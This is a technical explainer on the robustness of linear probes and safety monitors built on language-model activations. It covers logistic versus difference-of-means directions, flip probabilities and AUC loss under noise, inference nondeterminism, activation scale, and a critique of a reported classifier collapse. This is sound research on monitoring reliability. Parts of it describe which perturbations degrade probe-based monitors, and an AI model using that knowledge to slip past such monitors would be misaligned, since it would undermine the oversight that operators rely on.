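Logistic regression can give large weights to directions with little variance. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ and their means differ by Δ, its weights approach a multiple of Σ⁻¹Δ as the amount of data grows, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, each weight is the difference in means divided by the variance. A coordinate with a difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets a weight of 0.5, while one with a difference of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a weight of 10. Both separate the classes by one standard deviation, so they are equally informative, but a movement of 0.1 changes the score by 0.05 in the first and by 1 in the second.

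The cost in robustness is easy to calculate. Let φ be the angle between the probe direction and Δ, and put the boundary midway between the class means. Each mean is then

½‖Δ‖ cos φ

away from the boundary. This distance is largest for the difference of means, where φ is zero. Any other probe trades some of it for a smaller spread.

Sadeghi and Becker measured the size of this trade in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed the directions (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ for truthfulness and for sentiment at different values of λ. A small λ corrects strongly for the covariance, while a very large λ gives the difference of means. AUC was highest, at 0.96 to 0.98, when λ was close to the average variance per coordinate, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. At that λ, the direction's cosine with the difference of means was 0.25 to 0.46, so by the formula above, the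 class means were 2 to 4 times closer to the boundary of the more accurate probe than to that of the difference-of-means probe.

These directions came from a formula, and a trained logistic probe's direction can differ from them. When there are fewer training examples than coordinates, a linear probe can often separate the classes perfectly. In that case, as the penalty on large weights goes to zero, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

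Logistic regression is also more robust to some movements. In the two-coordinate example, these are the shifts that would bring a class mean to the boundary:

| Shift along | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate (standard deviation 2) | 5 | 1.25 |
| Second coordinate (standard deviation 0.5) | 0.625 | 2.5 |

Logistic regression tolerates four times as much movement in the coordinate that already varies a lot, and a quarter as much in the other coordinate. So it is the better choice if future movements resemble the variation in the training data, and a poor one if they are similar in size in every direction, as rounding errors might be.

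The tilt that *The Geometry of Truth* treats as a weakness of logistic regression is an advantage for a monitor whose inputs often vary in the second, oblique feature. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) illustrates how this variation shears both classes sideways. The tilted boundary runs parallel to the shear, so movement along the second feature changes the score of a difference-of-means probe but not that of logistic regression.

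A probe can also put weight on low-variance directions that have nothing to do with the property. Emneby and colleagues show this for regression probes, which predict a number instead of a class. Along each principal component (one of the uncorrelated directions that together make up the variance), the fitted weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ the penalty on large weights. Even an irrelevant component has some covariance with the target by chance, typically σ_vσ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. Without a penalty, its weight is then about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v shrinks. With a penalty, the weight goes to zero instead.

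The birth-year probes fit this account. The team used 8,000 prompts, and 3,976 of the 4,096 components had covariances with birth year no larger than chance could explain. The variance along the unpenalised probe's direction was 0.021, so a movement of length 1 along it equals about seven standard deviations of the normal variation in that direction, compared with half a standard deviation for the penalised probe. When the team held out a fifth of the data, the unpenalised probe's squared error was 0.05 on the training examples and 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the penalised probe's was 0.27 and 0.28.

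Held-out data do not always give such a warning. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, the unpenalised probe's directions had a variance of about 10⁻⁸, against 5 for the penalised probe's. Yet the unpenalised probe's error on held-out sequences was about ten times lower. Comparing only the errors would therefore favour a probe that a tiny perturbation could disrupt. The theory does not cover logistic probes, but dividing by the variance creates a similar risk for them.

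Chance also makes the direction less reproducible. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted directions to separate halves of the same data. For English text in one model, the cosine between the two directions was 0.86 for difference of means but only 0.52 for logistic probes. Two logistic probes for the same property can therefore be sensitive to quite different movements just because they were trained on different examples. But for Yoruba text, neither method gave reproducible directions, with cosines of 0.11 and −0.02.

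How much the choice of method matters depends on the data. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) fitted probes to representations of instruction hierarchy (which of several conflicting instructions takes priority). All of its methods separated the classes well, but the difference of means had an average absolute cosine of only 0.07 with the logistic direction and 0.02 with a covariance-corrected one. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 between the logistic and difference-of-means directions for compassion in two models. For honesty in one of these models, where the classes overlapped more, the cosine was 0.80. When two directions nearly coincide, the probes are sensitive to nearly the same movements, and computing the cosine is an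 easy way to check whether they do.

### When the boundary tilts

Perpendicular movement can still matter if the boundary is uncertain. Models such as CLIP embed images and captions in a common space, and a user can classify an image by finding the nearest caption. The boundary between captions x₁ and x₂ is a hyperplane perpendicular to x₁ − x₂, so the captions determine the classifier's weights. In these models the images lie well apart from the captions, and researchers call the vector between the two groups' means the modality gap.

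Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* that the gap is left over from the start of training, when images and captions form two tight, separate clusters. Training first shrinks each cluster along the line between them, which is another way uneven variance arises. It then aligns the clusters in the remaining directions and leaves the gap in place, nearly perpendicular to the differences between captions. Shifting all captions by the same amount along such a perpendicular direction does not change which caption is nearest to each image, so clean accuracy stays the same.

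But the translation does change robustness to noise in the captions. Such noise tilts the boundary, and a tilt has more effect on images further from the pivot. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.1 and lies a distance of 1 along the boundary from the midpoint between the captions. A tilt of 5.7° about that midpoint is enough to change its classification. At a distance of 0.2, it takes 26.6°. If noise adds a vector η to the weights, the score of an image at y, measured from the midpoint, changes by η·y. When the noise in each caption is independent, with variance σ² in every coordinate, this change has variance 2σ²‖y‖². Closing the gap shortens y, which reduces this variance, but doesn't change the noise-free score w·y.

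Chowers and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the caption embeddings of several models of this kind and counted how often the nearest caption stayed the same. This share rose steadily as they closed the gap, while clean accuracy stayed level. Real gaps are not exactly perpendicular to the caption differences, so the team first removed the part of the gap that was not perpendicular. Closing the gap also helped when they rounded the embeddings coarsely. It even improved accuracy with reworded captions, although rewording shifts all captions in a similar way, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

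The rule about perpendicular movement assumes fixed weights, so the result is consistent with it. If the noise were on the image's own embedding, closing the gap would make no difference, since the margin stays the same. The same algebra applies to an ordinary linear probe when an engineer rounds the weights or refits them on a new sample. An error η in the weights changes the score by η·h, which can be large if the representations share a large mean. Subtracting that mean before fitting the probe removes its contribution to the change in score.

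## What does random noise do to a probe?

Suppose every coordinate of a representation picks up independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Write η for the noise vector. It changes a linear probe's score s by w·η, which is a sum of independent Gaussian terms and so is Gaussian too, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖. The probability that this change flips the prediction is

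P(flip) = Φ(−|s| / (σ‖w‖)) = Φ(−margin/σ)

as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) also derives. A prediction with a margin of σ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 2σ flips 2.3% of the time. At 3σ the figure is 0.13%. Right at the boundary it is 50%, and more noise cannot push it any higher.

The formula does not depend on the number of coordinates d. The noise vector gets longer as d grows, with a length of about σ√d, but this cancels the 1/√d effect of random directions described in the previous section. With 4,096 coordinates and a noise level of 1, the noise vector has a length of about 64, but a prediction with a margin of 2 flips 2.3% of the time, the same as with two coordinates.

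An engineer can also invert the formula to estimate the margin without seeing the weights. If a share p of noisy copies get a different prediction, the margin is −σΦ⁻¹(p). Randomized smoothing applies this idea to nonlinear classifiers. It takes the majority prediction over many noisy copies of an input and computes a certified radius from the share of copies that agree. For a linear classifier with two classes, the majority prediction is the same as the prediction without noise and the certified radius equals the margin, so smoothing a linear probe this way gains nothing.

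### From single predictions to accuracy

To get the expected accuracy on a dataset, count the margin mᵢ of example i as negative if the probe classifies it wrongly. Example i is then correct under noise with probability Φ(mᵢ/σ), and the expected accuracy is the average of these probabilities. Suppose five examples have signed margins of 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5:

| Noise level σ | Expected accuracy | Expected share of predictions that flip |
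|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 76% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 37% |

Accuracy falls by much less than the share of predictions that flip, because noise also corrects some mistakes. In this example, the last two predictions are equally likely to flip, and their effects on accuracy cancel.

Something similar happens in general when the noise is small. Only examples near the boundary are then likely to flip. If p(m) is the density of signed margins across the dataset, averaging the flip probability over it gives

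share of flips ≈ 0.8 σ p(0)

loss of accuracy ≈ ½ σ² p′(0)

Noise makes some correct predictions wrong and some wrong predictions correct. These flips cancel except to the extent that correct predictions outnumber wrong ones near the decision boundary, so the loss of accuracy depends on the slope p′(0). Halving the noise halves the number of flips but cuts the loss of accuracy to a quarter. For two Gaussian classes with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2 apart, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 flips 1.9% of predictions but lowers accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points.

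### The loss of AUC

Let τ be the spread within a class along the probe direction. Independent noise leaves the class means where they are and raises the variance along that direction from τ² to τ² + σ². The class separation d′ is therefore divided by √(1 + σ²/τ²). If the scores in each class are Gaussian, it follows from AUC = Φ(d′/√2) that

AUC with noise = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC without noise) / √(1 + σ²/τ²) )

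Medical statisticians use the same formula for diagnostic tests with measurement error. Wang and Feng (2023), in *A Flexible Method for Diagnostic Accuracy with Biomarker Measurement Error*, give the example of a test whose error is as large as the natural variation within each group. An AUC of 0.83 then drops to 0.75. For probes that start at 0.90 and 0.99, the formula gives:

| σ/τ | AUC, if 0.90 before | AUC, if 0.99 before |
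|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

AUC approaches chance slowly because, for large σ, the class separation shrinks only in proportion to 1/σ. Lowering an AUC from 0.90 to 0.51 takes noise about fifty times the spread. If a probe drops that far under noise no larger than the spread, something besides independent Gaussian noise must be contributing.

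Because τ differs between probes, the same noise can harm one probe much more than another. The earlier sections compared two probes on Gaussian classes whose means differ by (2, 1) and whose standard deviations along the two axes are 2 and 0.5. The logistic probe has τ = 0.55, and the difference-of-means probe has τ = 1.80.

| Noise level σ | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, difference of means |
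|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Logistic regression ranks the examples better until the noise level reaches 1, and worse after that.

Noise can harm a monitor with a high threshold more than the drop in AUC suggests. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.99 and a threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts, which is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean score. Adding noise with the same standard deviation as the scores widens their distribution, so the threshold is now only 1.64 standard deviations above the mean and the monitor flags 5% of benign prompts. The share of harmful prompts it catches falls from 83% to 75%, while AUC only drops to 0.95.

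These figures all assume Gaussian scores. Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015), in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, simulated skewed, log-normal scores and found that using the Gaussian formula to recover the noise-free AUC gave considerably more biased results than a method without that assumption. If the noise is Gaussian, a probe's expected AUC can be computed simply for any distribution of scores. A positive example that lies a distance g above a negative one along the probe direction still ranks higher under noise with probability Φ(g/(σ√2)), and averaging this probability over all positive-negative pairs gives the expected AUC.

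### Uneven noise

Noise in real systems may be larger in some directions than in others, or correlated between coordinates. If it has covariance matrix Σ_η, the change in score has variance wᵀΣ_ηw, and the flip probability becomes

P(flip) = Φ(−|s| / √(wᵀΣ_ηw))

The formulas for accuracy and AUC still hold if σ is redefined as the standard deviation of the noise along the probe direction. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, prove bounds that depend on w and the covariance in the same way, and extend them to nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the input.

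The direction of the noise can matter far more than its total size. With 4,096 coordinates, independent noise has 1/4,096 of its variance along the probe direction. If that share rose to 1% while the total variance stayed the same, the standard deviation of the noise along the probe direction would be 6.4 times as large. A prediction with a margin of 2 standard deviations of the original noise would then flip 38% of the time instead of 2.3%.

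Rounding errors are closer to uniform than Gaussian, but a weighted sum of thousands of them is nearly Gaussian if they are roughly independent and no small group of weights dominates. An earlier section showed that rounding 4,096 activations smaller than 8 to bfloat16 can move the representation by at most 1 along the probe direction. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over ±1/64, the movement has a standard deviation of only 0.009, so a margin of 0.05 makes a flip extremely unlikely. If a probe relies on a single coordinate, however, the errors do not average out, and under Franceschi and colleagues' bounds, random rounding errors are as harmful as worst-case ones, up to a constant factor.

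The formulas also assume that the noise averages to zero, which may not hold if it enters before some of the network's nonlinear layers. For example, some units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a unit outputs 0 for an input of 0, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to that input raises the average output to about 0.4. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, report shifts in the average for a large proportion of the language-model features they examined, after rewording prompts without changing their meaning. If the average shift moves a representation a distance c towards the boundary, the flip probability is roughly Φ(−(margin − c)/σ), which exceeds one half when c is greater than the margin.

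### Many classes

With several classes, each rival gets its own chance to overtake the winner. The probability that rival j ends up ahead of the winning class y is Φ(−(s_y − s_j)/(σ‖w_y − w_j‖)), and adding these up over all rivals gives an upper bound on the flip probability. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, derive another bound for a linear classifier with K classes. If m is the gap between the top two scores and no weight vector is longer than B, then

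P(flip) ≤ exp( −½ (m/(2σB) − √(2 log(K − 1)))² )

whenever the expression in the outer brackets is positive. Otherwise the bound gives no information. The term for the number of classes grows slowly, from 2.1 for ten classes to 4.8 for 100,000. If the classifier is a language model choosing its next token from a vocabulary of that size, m would have to exceed about 10σB before the bound is of any use, and the top two tokens are often nearly tied.

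### Numerical noise on a fixed prompt

Rounding error is a source of noise in almost every deployed language model. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes requests in batches, and many of its routines split up long sums differently depending on the batch size. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations from one minute to the next.

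Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how changes in batch size and number format affect probes. Khatri ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in float32, bfloat16 and float16, which has three more bits of precision than bfloat16 but a much smaller range. Khatri trained 768 probes, a third of them logistic regressions and the rest small neural networks, to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Each probe used activations from one layer and one token, either the last prompt token or the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token. Khatri trained each probe at batch size 4 in one format and tested it at other batch sizes and in other formats.

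In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved the prompt's representation by a median of 0.5% to 1.3% of its norm, depending on the model. For Gemma, this was slightly more than converting from float32 to bfloat16 moved it. In float16 the movement was about eight times smaller, as expected from its three extra bits of precision. Representations from batch sizes 4 and 16 were about as far apart as those from batch sizes 4 and 8, so each batch size acted like a fresh draw of noise, with no steady trend.

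This noise hardly affected the probes. Over 1,392 tests on the prompt's last token, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. When Khatri compared runs example by example, using final-layer probes trained on float32 activations, only 0.076% of predictions differed. Changing the batch size flipped 0.143% of predictions in bfloat16, 0.018% in float16 and none in float32. Both the noise and the flip rate were about eight times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, which fits the rule that small noise causes flips in proportion to σ. This comparison is rough because only the bfloat16 figure includes Gemma.

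Some of the noise lay in directions that the probes used. Khatri measured its variance along the 50 principal components in which the representations varied most, and components with more variance in the data tended to have more noise (a rank correlation of 0.88). If the noise covariance were proportional to the covariance within a class, σ/τ would be the same for every probe direction, and a probe that relied on low-variance directions would be no more vulnerable than any other. A ratio of 0.1 would then reduce any probe's class separation by just 0.5%. But a rank correlation doesn't establish proportionality, and the 50 components leave out most of the low-variance directions in which an unpenalised probe can have large weights.

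Rounding to float16 can also make activations invalid, because the largest number float16 can store is 65,504. Gemma's activations exceeded this limit, so all values became invalid at the three deeper layers Khatri recorded. No margin protects a probe against this, and Khatri excluded these runs from the results.

### When noise changes the text

A tiny change can have a much larger effect while a model is generating text. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, rounding can decide which one the model picks. Runs that pick different tokens then drift further apart. Khatri had the models always choose the highest-scoring token, so sampling added no randomness. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of examples, about 15 times the rate at which it flipped the probes' predictions from the same activations. By the 20th token, the two runs had different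 tokens in 25% of examples, compared with 3.6% in float16 and zero in float32.

The following table gives the share of probe predictions that differed between two runs, pooled over changes in batch size and number format. An example counts as having the same text if the tokens matched at all four positions Khatri recorded.

| Token the probe reads | All examples | Same text | Different text | Average change in accuracy (points) |
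|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

At the 20th token, nine times as many predictions flipped as the change in accuracy would suggest. Of these, 6,671 flipped in one direction and 6,813 in the other, and AUC changed by at most 0.05 percentage points. Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often predictions agree on individual examples. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) applies the same approach to the answers of diffusion language models, which produce text by a different process.

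The overall flip rate of 2.76% combines flips where the text changed with flips where only rounding differed. The text differed in about 21% of examples, and these account for about 96% of the flips. Rounding on identical text causes at most about 4%, and possibly less, because some texts that matched at the recorded tokens could have differed between them. The overall rate alone is therefore a poor reason to retrain the probe for larger margins against rounding noise.

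The overall rate is also specific to one configuration. Among examples whose text changed, the flip rate at the 20th token was between 12.5% and 15.8% for every kind of numerical change that altered any text. The number format mainly affected how often the text changed, and had little effect on how often the probe flipped when it did. An operator who switches from bfloat16 to float16 can therefore expect far fewer flips from the same probe.

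When two runs produce different text, a flip in the probe's prediction is not necessarily an error either. If a monitor judges the model's answers and those answers differ, both predictions may be correct. In Khatri's tasks, the labels described the prompt, so the correct label stayed the same, but the probes were about as accurate on texts that had diverged as on texts that had not.

An engineer can measure the effect of rounding alone by running one fixed text through both configurations and counting the predictions that differ. Letting each configuration generate its own text gives the combined effect of rounding and changed text. If most flips come from changed text, the fix has to be made in the server. Thinking Machines published routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025)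 describes bringing this approach to SGLang, a program for serving language models. An engineer can also run the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration and apply the probe to those activations. This removes the rounding noise from the probe's input, although the text can still vary.

Khatri's low flip rates on fixed prompts may not hold for every monitor. Both tasks were fairly easy, the batches were small for a commercial server, and each probe was trained only once. Safety monitors often work with harder examples and smaller margins, so the same noise would cause more flips under the flip formula.

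## How should the size of a perturbation be measured?

The flip probability under noise depends on the noise level divided by the margin, and the loss of AUC depends on the noise level divided by the spread within a class, so the noise level alone cannot predict whether a probe will fail. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate would swamp a representation whose coordinates are around 0.1 but barely disturb one with coordinates around 100.

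Two experiments from 2026 show how much the choice of measure can affect the conclusions. In one, a trend during training mostly disappeared when the noise was scaled in proportion to the activations. In the other, the noise vector was about thirty times longer than its description suggests.

### Critical noise

One way to summarise a probe's tolerance to noise is to raise σ until accuracy falls below a chosen level. The σ at which this happens is called the critical noise, and a probe with low critical noise is fragile. If mᵢ is the signed margin of example i, the critical noise σ* for a linear probe solves

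(1/N) Σ Φ(mᵢ/σ*) = a

where a is the chosen accuracy. The left-hand side is the expected accuracy under noise from the previous section. If every example has the same margin m, critical noise is 3.9m for a = 60%, 1.5m for a = 75% and 0.8m for a = 90%, so two values are only comparable if they use the same a. The appeal of the measure is that accuracy stops at 100%, whereas margins, and with them critical noise, can keep growing.

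A 2026 experiment used critical noise to follow OLMo-2 1B, a small language model from the Allen Institute for AI, through early training. The institute publishes intermediate checkpoints, and the experiment covered 37 of them, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. At each of the model's 16 layers, a linear probe learned to tell sentences containing a morally loaded word from nearly identical neutral ones, for example with "betrayed" in place of "greeted". The noise was Gaussian, with seven values of σ from 0.1 to 100, each about three times the last. These are the averages over all layers, and over the early and late layers separately:

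| Training step | Accuracy | Critical noise | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 9.1 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 94% | 18.3 | 8.6 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 18.4 | 3.0 | 44 |
| 20,000 | 95% | 10.6 | 2.6 | 22 |
| 36,000 | 95% | 4.7 | 1.4 | 10 |

Accuracy levelled off by step 4,000, but critical noise later fell to a quarter of its peak. From step 1,000 onwards, critical noise was also higher in late layers than in early ones. Taken at face value, these results mean that the representation of moral language became more fragile as training went on, and that the early layers were the most fragile.

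### The effect of activation scale

Both patterns mostly reflect the scale of the activations. Rescaling a layer's activations rescales the margins, as an earlier section showed, and changes critical noise by the same factor, without separating the classes any better.

In OLMo-2 1B, the root-mean-square (RMS) value of the activations, the typical size of a coordinate, grows with depth from 0.13 in the early layers to about 1 in the late ones. Noise with σ = 1 is therefore nearly eight times as large as a typical activation in an early layer and about as large as one in a late layer.

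To correct for this, the experiment scaled the activations at each layer and checkpoint to an RMS value of 1, trained new probes, and added noise on the new scale. Average critical noise then stayed nearly level, measuring 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. Before rescaling, critical noise in late layers was 14.7 times that in early layers at step 10,000 and 7.1 times at step 36,000. After rescaling, this ratio stayed between 1.8 and 3.1, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints critical noise no longer rose steadily from early to middle to late layers.

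Replication does not protect against this kind of error. A second set of probes had to use context, for example to distinguish a lie told to protect someone from one told to humiliate them. Their raw critical noise, averaged over four splits of the data, fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000. The fall was much larger than the variation between splits and passed a test fixed in advance, but it came mostly from the size of the activations. With rescaled activations, critical noise rose slightly after accuracy had levelled off, from 4.1 to 5.9. The raw fall is therefore not good evidence that the model's representation of moral context was becoming brittle.

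Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, had already described how scale creates tolerance to noise. They trained small image and speech classifiers, injected Gaussian noise after one layer at a time, and measured the noise level at which accuracy fell halfway from its best value to chance. Networks trained with the noise became more robust, partly by learning larger weights, which produce larger activations. In a small image classifier with normalisation layers, unrestricted weights were on average 13 to 51 times larger than weights kept between −1 and 1, and the network tolerated more noise. Larger activations do not help against multiplicative noise, which multiplies each activation by a random factor and so grows with it.

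Whether to use raw or rescaled noise depends on where the noise comes from. Borras and colleagues were interested in analog chips, whose circuits can add noise of a fixed size regardless of the size of the activation. Larger activations are safer against such noise, so raw critical noise is the right measure. Floating-point rounding errors grow with the activations, so raw critical noise would make the late layers of OLMo-2 look safer from rounding than they are.

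### What RMS scaling leaves out

Even after the activations were rescaled to the same RMS value, critical noise was still about twice as high in late layers as in early ones. This doesn't show that late layers represent the property more robustly, because the spread of activations along the probe direction determines the loss of AUC, and rescaling equalises only their overall size.

A single extreme coordinate can distort the comparison between layers. Suppose one layer has 1,000 coordinates of typical size 1, and another has the same 1,000 plus one of size 100. The second layer's RMS value is 3.3. Dividing by it makes the other 1,000 coordinates 3.3 times smaller, so a probe that uses only those coordinates appears 3.3 times as fragile as it does on the first layer, although it has the same information. Residual streams contain such coordinates, so this could easily matter in practice.

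A stricter control would give the noise the same shape as the data. If Σ is the covariance within a class and the noise has covariance k²Σ, its standard deviation along any probe direction is k times the spread within a class. For two equally large Gaussian classes with the threshold midway between them, the expected accuracy is

Φ( d′ / (2√(1 + k²)) )

and the critical value of k depends only on the class separation d′ and the chosen accuracy. With a = 60%, critical k is 6.4 for a probe that starts at 95% accuracy, 9.1 for one at 99% and 12.2 for one at 99.9%. On this scale, critical noise is therefore another way of expressing class separation. It can still be useful when accuracy is close to its ceiling, but it isn't a separate property of the representation. The OLMo experiment did not include this control.

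### A comparison that survives rescaling

Scale is less of a problem when the layer and the starting model are the same. The experiment also fine-tuned three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint for 1,000 steps each. One was trained on fairy tales and fables, another on general prose by Darwin, and the third on short moral statements built from templates, such as "Stealing is wrong". LoRA, the fine-tuning method, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

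The probes were 74% to 75% accurate on all three copies. Average raw critical noise was 7.4 for the fables, 6.9 for Darwin and 5.6 for the moral statements, but the copy trained on moral statements had activations about 10% smaller than the other two. The noise grid was also coarser than in the main experiment. Most layers tolerated even its highest level, so their true critical noise was unknown. Rescaling these capped values reversed the order of the copies.

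Solving for σ* directly from the margins avoids the grid and gives a raw critical noise of 2.90 for the moral statements, compared with 4.11 and 4.63 for the other two corpora. After rescaling, the values were 1.37, 1.75 and 1.87. The order stayed the same, but scale had accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. The rescaled difference between fables and moral statements was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91.

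That is weak evidence that the training text had an effect. The interval barely excludes zero, and it does not include the variation between runs because there was only one fine-tuning run per corpus. The proposed explanation is that the model memorised the templates, which left the probe with small margins. The training loss on the moral statements did fall from 5.5 to 1.0, far more than on the other texts, but the experiment did not test whether memorisation caused the small margins.

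### A reported collapse at a noise level of 0.02

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports the much more alarming result that tiny changes in a language model's representations reduce a safety classifier's performance to chance. It concludes that developers must retrain such classifiers after every model update.

The probe was a logistic regression that detected toxic comments. The team drew a balanced sample of 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news sites, and used 7,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The probe's inputs were the last token's vectors from Qwen-0.6B, a base model, and Qwen-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. According to the paper, these vectors have 896 and 1,024 coordinates respectively. The team scaled each vector to length one and standardised the coordinates before fitting the probe. AUC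 on unchanged test data was 0.85 to 0.90.

The team simulated drift by moving the test vectors and scaling them back to length one, rather than by updating the model. In the Gaussian case, they added independent noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. AUC fell by less than 5% for σ below 0.01 but was near chance for σ above 0.02. It was 0.4975 at σ = 0.028 and between 0.50 and 0.52 as σ rose further to 0.10.

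The classifier's average confidence (the probability it assigned to its own answer) fell only from 0.85 to 0.73 after the change, although accuracy dropped to 51.7%. Of the wrong answers, 72% had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who watched only average confidence could therefore miss the failure, and Sahoo and colleagues recommend checking on fresh labelled data instead.

They also report that the classes were about 20% less well separated in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model, and suggest that alignment training makes models harder to monitor. But the instruction-tuned model had 4 billion parameters and the base model 0.6 billion, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to instruction tuning and how much to size.

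### Checking the size of the noise

The paper describes noise of σ = 0.02 as 2% of the vector's length and a rotation of about 1°. That would be right if 0.02 were the length of the whole noise vector, but in the Gaussian case it is the standard deviation in each coordinate. With 896 coordinates, the noise vector's length is about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

or 60% of the length of the representation. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to the vector it is added to, so the angle is about arctan(0.6), or 31°. For a rotation of 1°, σ would have to be about 0.0006.

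The other two kinds of simulated drift use σ differently. In one, the team added the same vector to every representation, with length σ and a direction chosen at random. In the other, they applied one approximate rotation to all representations, by an angle of 90° times σ. The same σ therefore stands for very different movements:

| Simulated drift | Length at σ = 0.02 | Angle at σ = 0.02 | Length at σ = 0.15 | Angle at σ = 0.15 |
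|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.60 | 31° | 4.5 | 77° |
| Shared shift | 0.02 | 1.1° | 0.15 | 8.5° |
| Rotation | 0.03 | 1.8° | 0.24 | 13.5° |

Sahoo and colleagues report that all three perturbations reduced AUC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest σ, and take this as a sign that the classifier is fragile whatever the mechanism. But the perturbations move the representations by very different distances, so their similar effect on AUC needs an explanation.

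### Can the noise account for the collapse?

The paper explains the collapse with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared score divided by the variance of the noise in the score. Assuming a typical score of 1 and a weight vector of length √d, the ratio at σ = 0.02 is

1 / (896 × 0.02²) ≈ 2.79

which the team places just below a threshold of about 3, where they say classification drops to chance. The flip formula has no such threshold. The ratio is the square of margin/σ, so it corresponds to a margin of 1.67σ and a flip probability of Φ(−1.67), or about 5%. Another passage in the paper puts the ratio near 1, which would mean 16% flips. To bring the flip probability to 49%, the ratio would have to be about 0.0006.

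This calculation leaves out standardisation, which can make the noise much more harmful. The weights apply to standardised coordinates, but σ = 0.02 refers to the original ones. A unit vector with 896 coordinates has a typical coordinate size of 0.033, and the standard deviations across comments are smaller still if the vectors share a large common mean. For example, if the average cosine between two comments' vectors is 0.99, a typical standard deviation is 0.0033, and the noise is six times as large. An AUC of 0.90 would then fall to 0.58 if the coordinates were uncorrelated. A probe that relies on directions with unusually little variance could fall even closer to chance.

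So Gaussian noise of this size could ruin the classifier, but it should not do so as abruptly as the paper reports. Multiplying σ by 2.8 can divide the class separation by at most 2.8, however much standardisation magnifies the noise. If AUC starts at 0.85 and is still 0.80 at σ = 0.01, roughly the largest drop there consistent with the paper's results, then with Gaussian scores it should be at least 0.62 at σ = 0.028. The paper reports 0.4975. Scaling the vectors back to length one hardly changes this, because it shrinks the signal and the noise together, by nearly the same factor for every comment.

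The confidence figures do not fit either. Noise that buries the difference between the classes also pushes scores far from zero in both directions, which makes the classifier more confident. As the previous section showed, lowering an AUC from 0.90 to 0.51 takes noise of about fifty times the spread within a class. For a probe that was well calibrated beforehand, average confidence would then be about 99%. The reported average fell to 0.73. (One of the paper's charts does have the confidence of wrong answers approaching 1, but that is hard to reconcile with the average.)

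The clearest discrepancy is in the result for the shared shift, where the paper reports that AUC falls to about 0.5. A shared shift moves every score equally and so, as Shire and Kim also note, leaves AUC unchanged. Standardisation makes no difference, because the shift is still the same for every comment after each coordinate has its mean subtracted and is divided by its standard deviation. Scaling back to length one does affect comments slightly differently, but a random direction has a cosine of only about 0.03 with a typical vector. At σ = 0.15 the scaling factors would therefore differ by around half a percentage point, and AUC should barely change.

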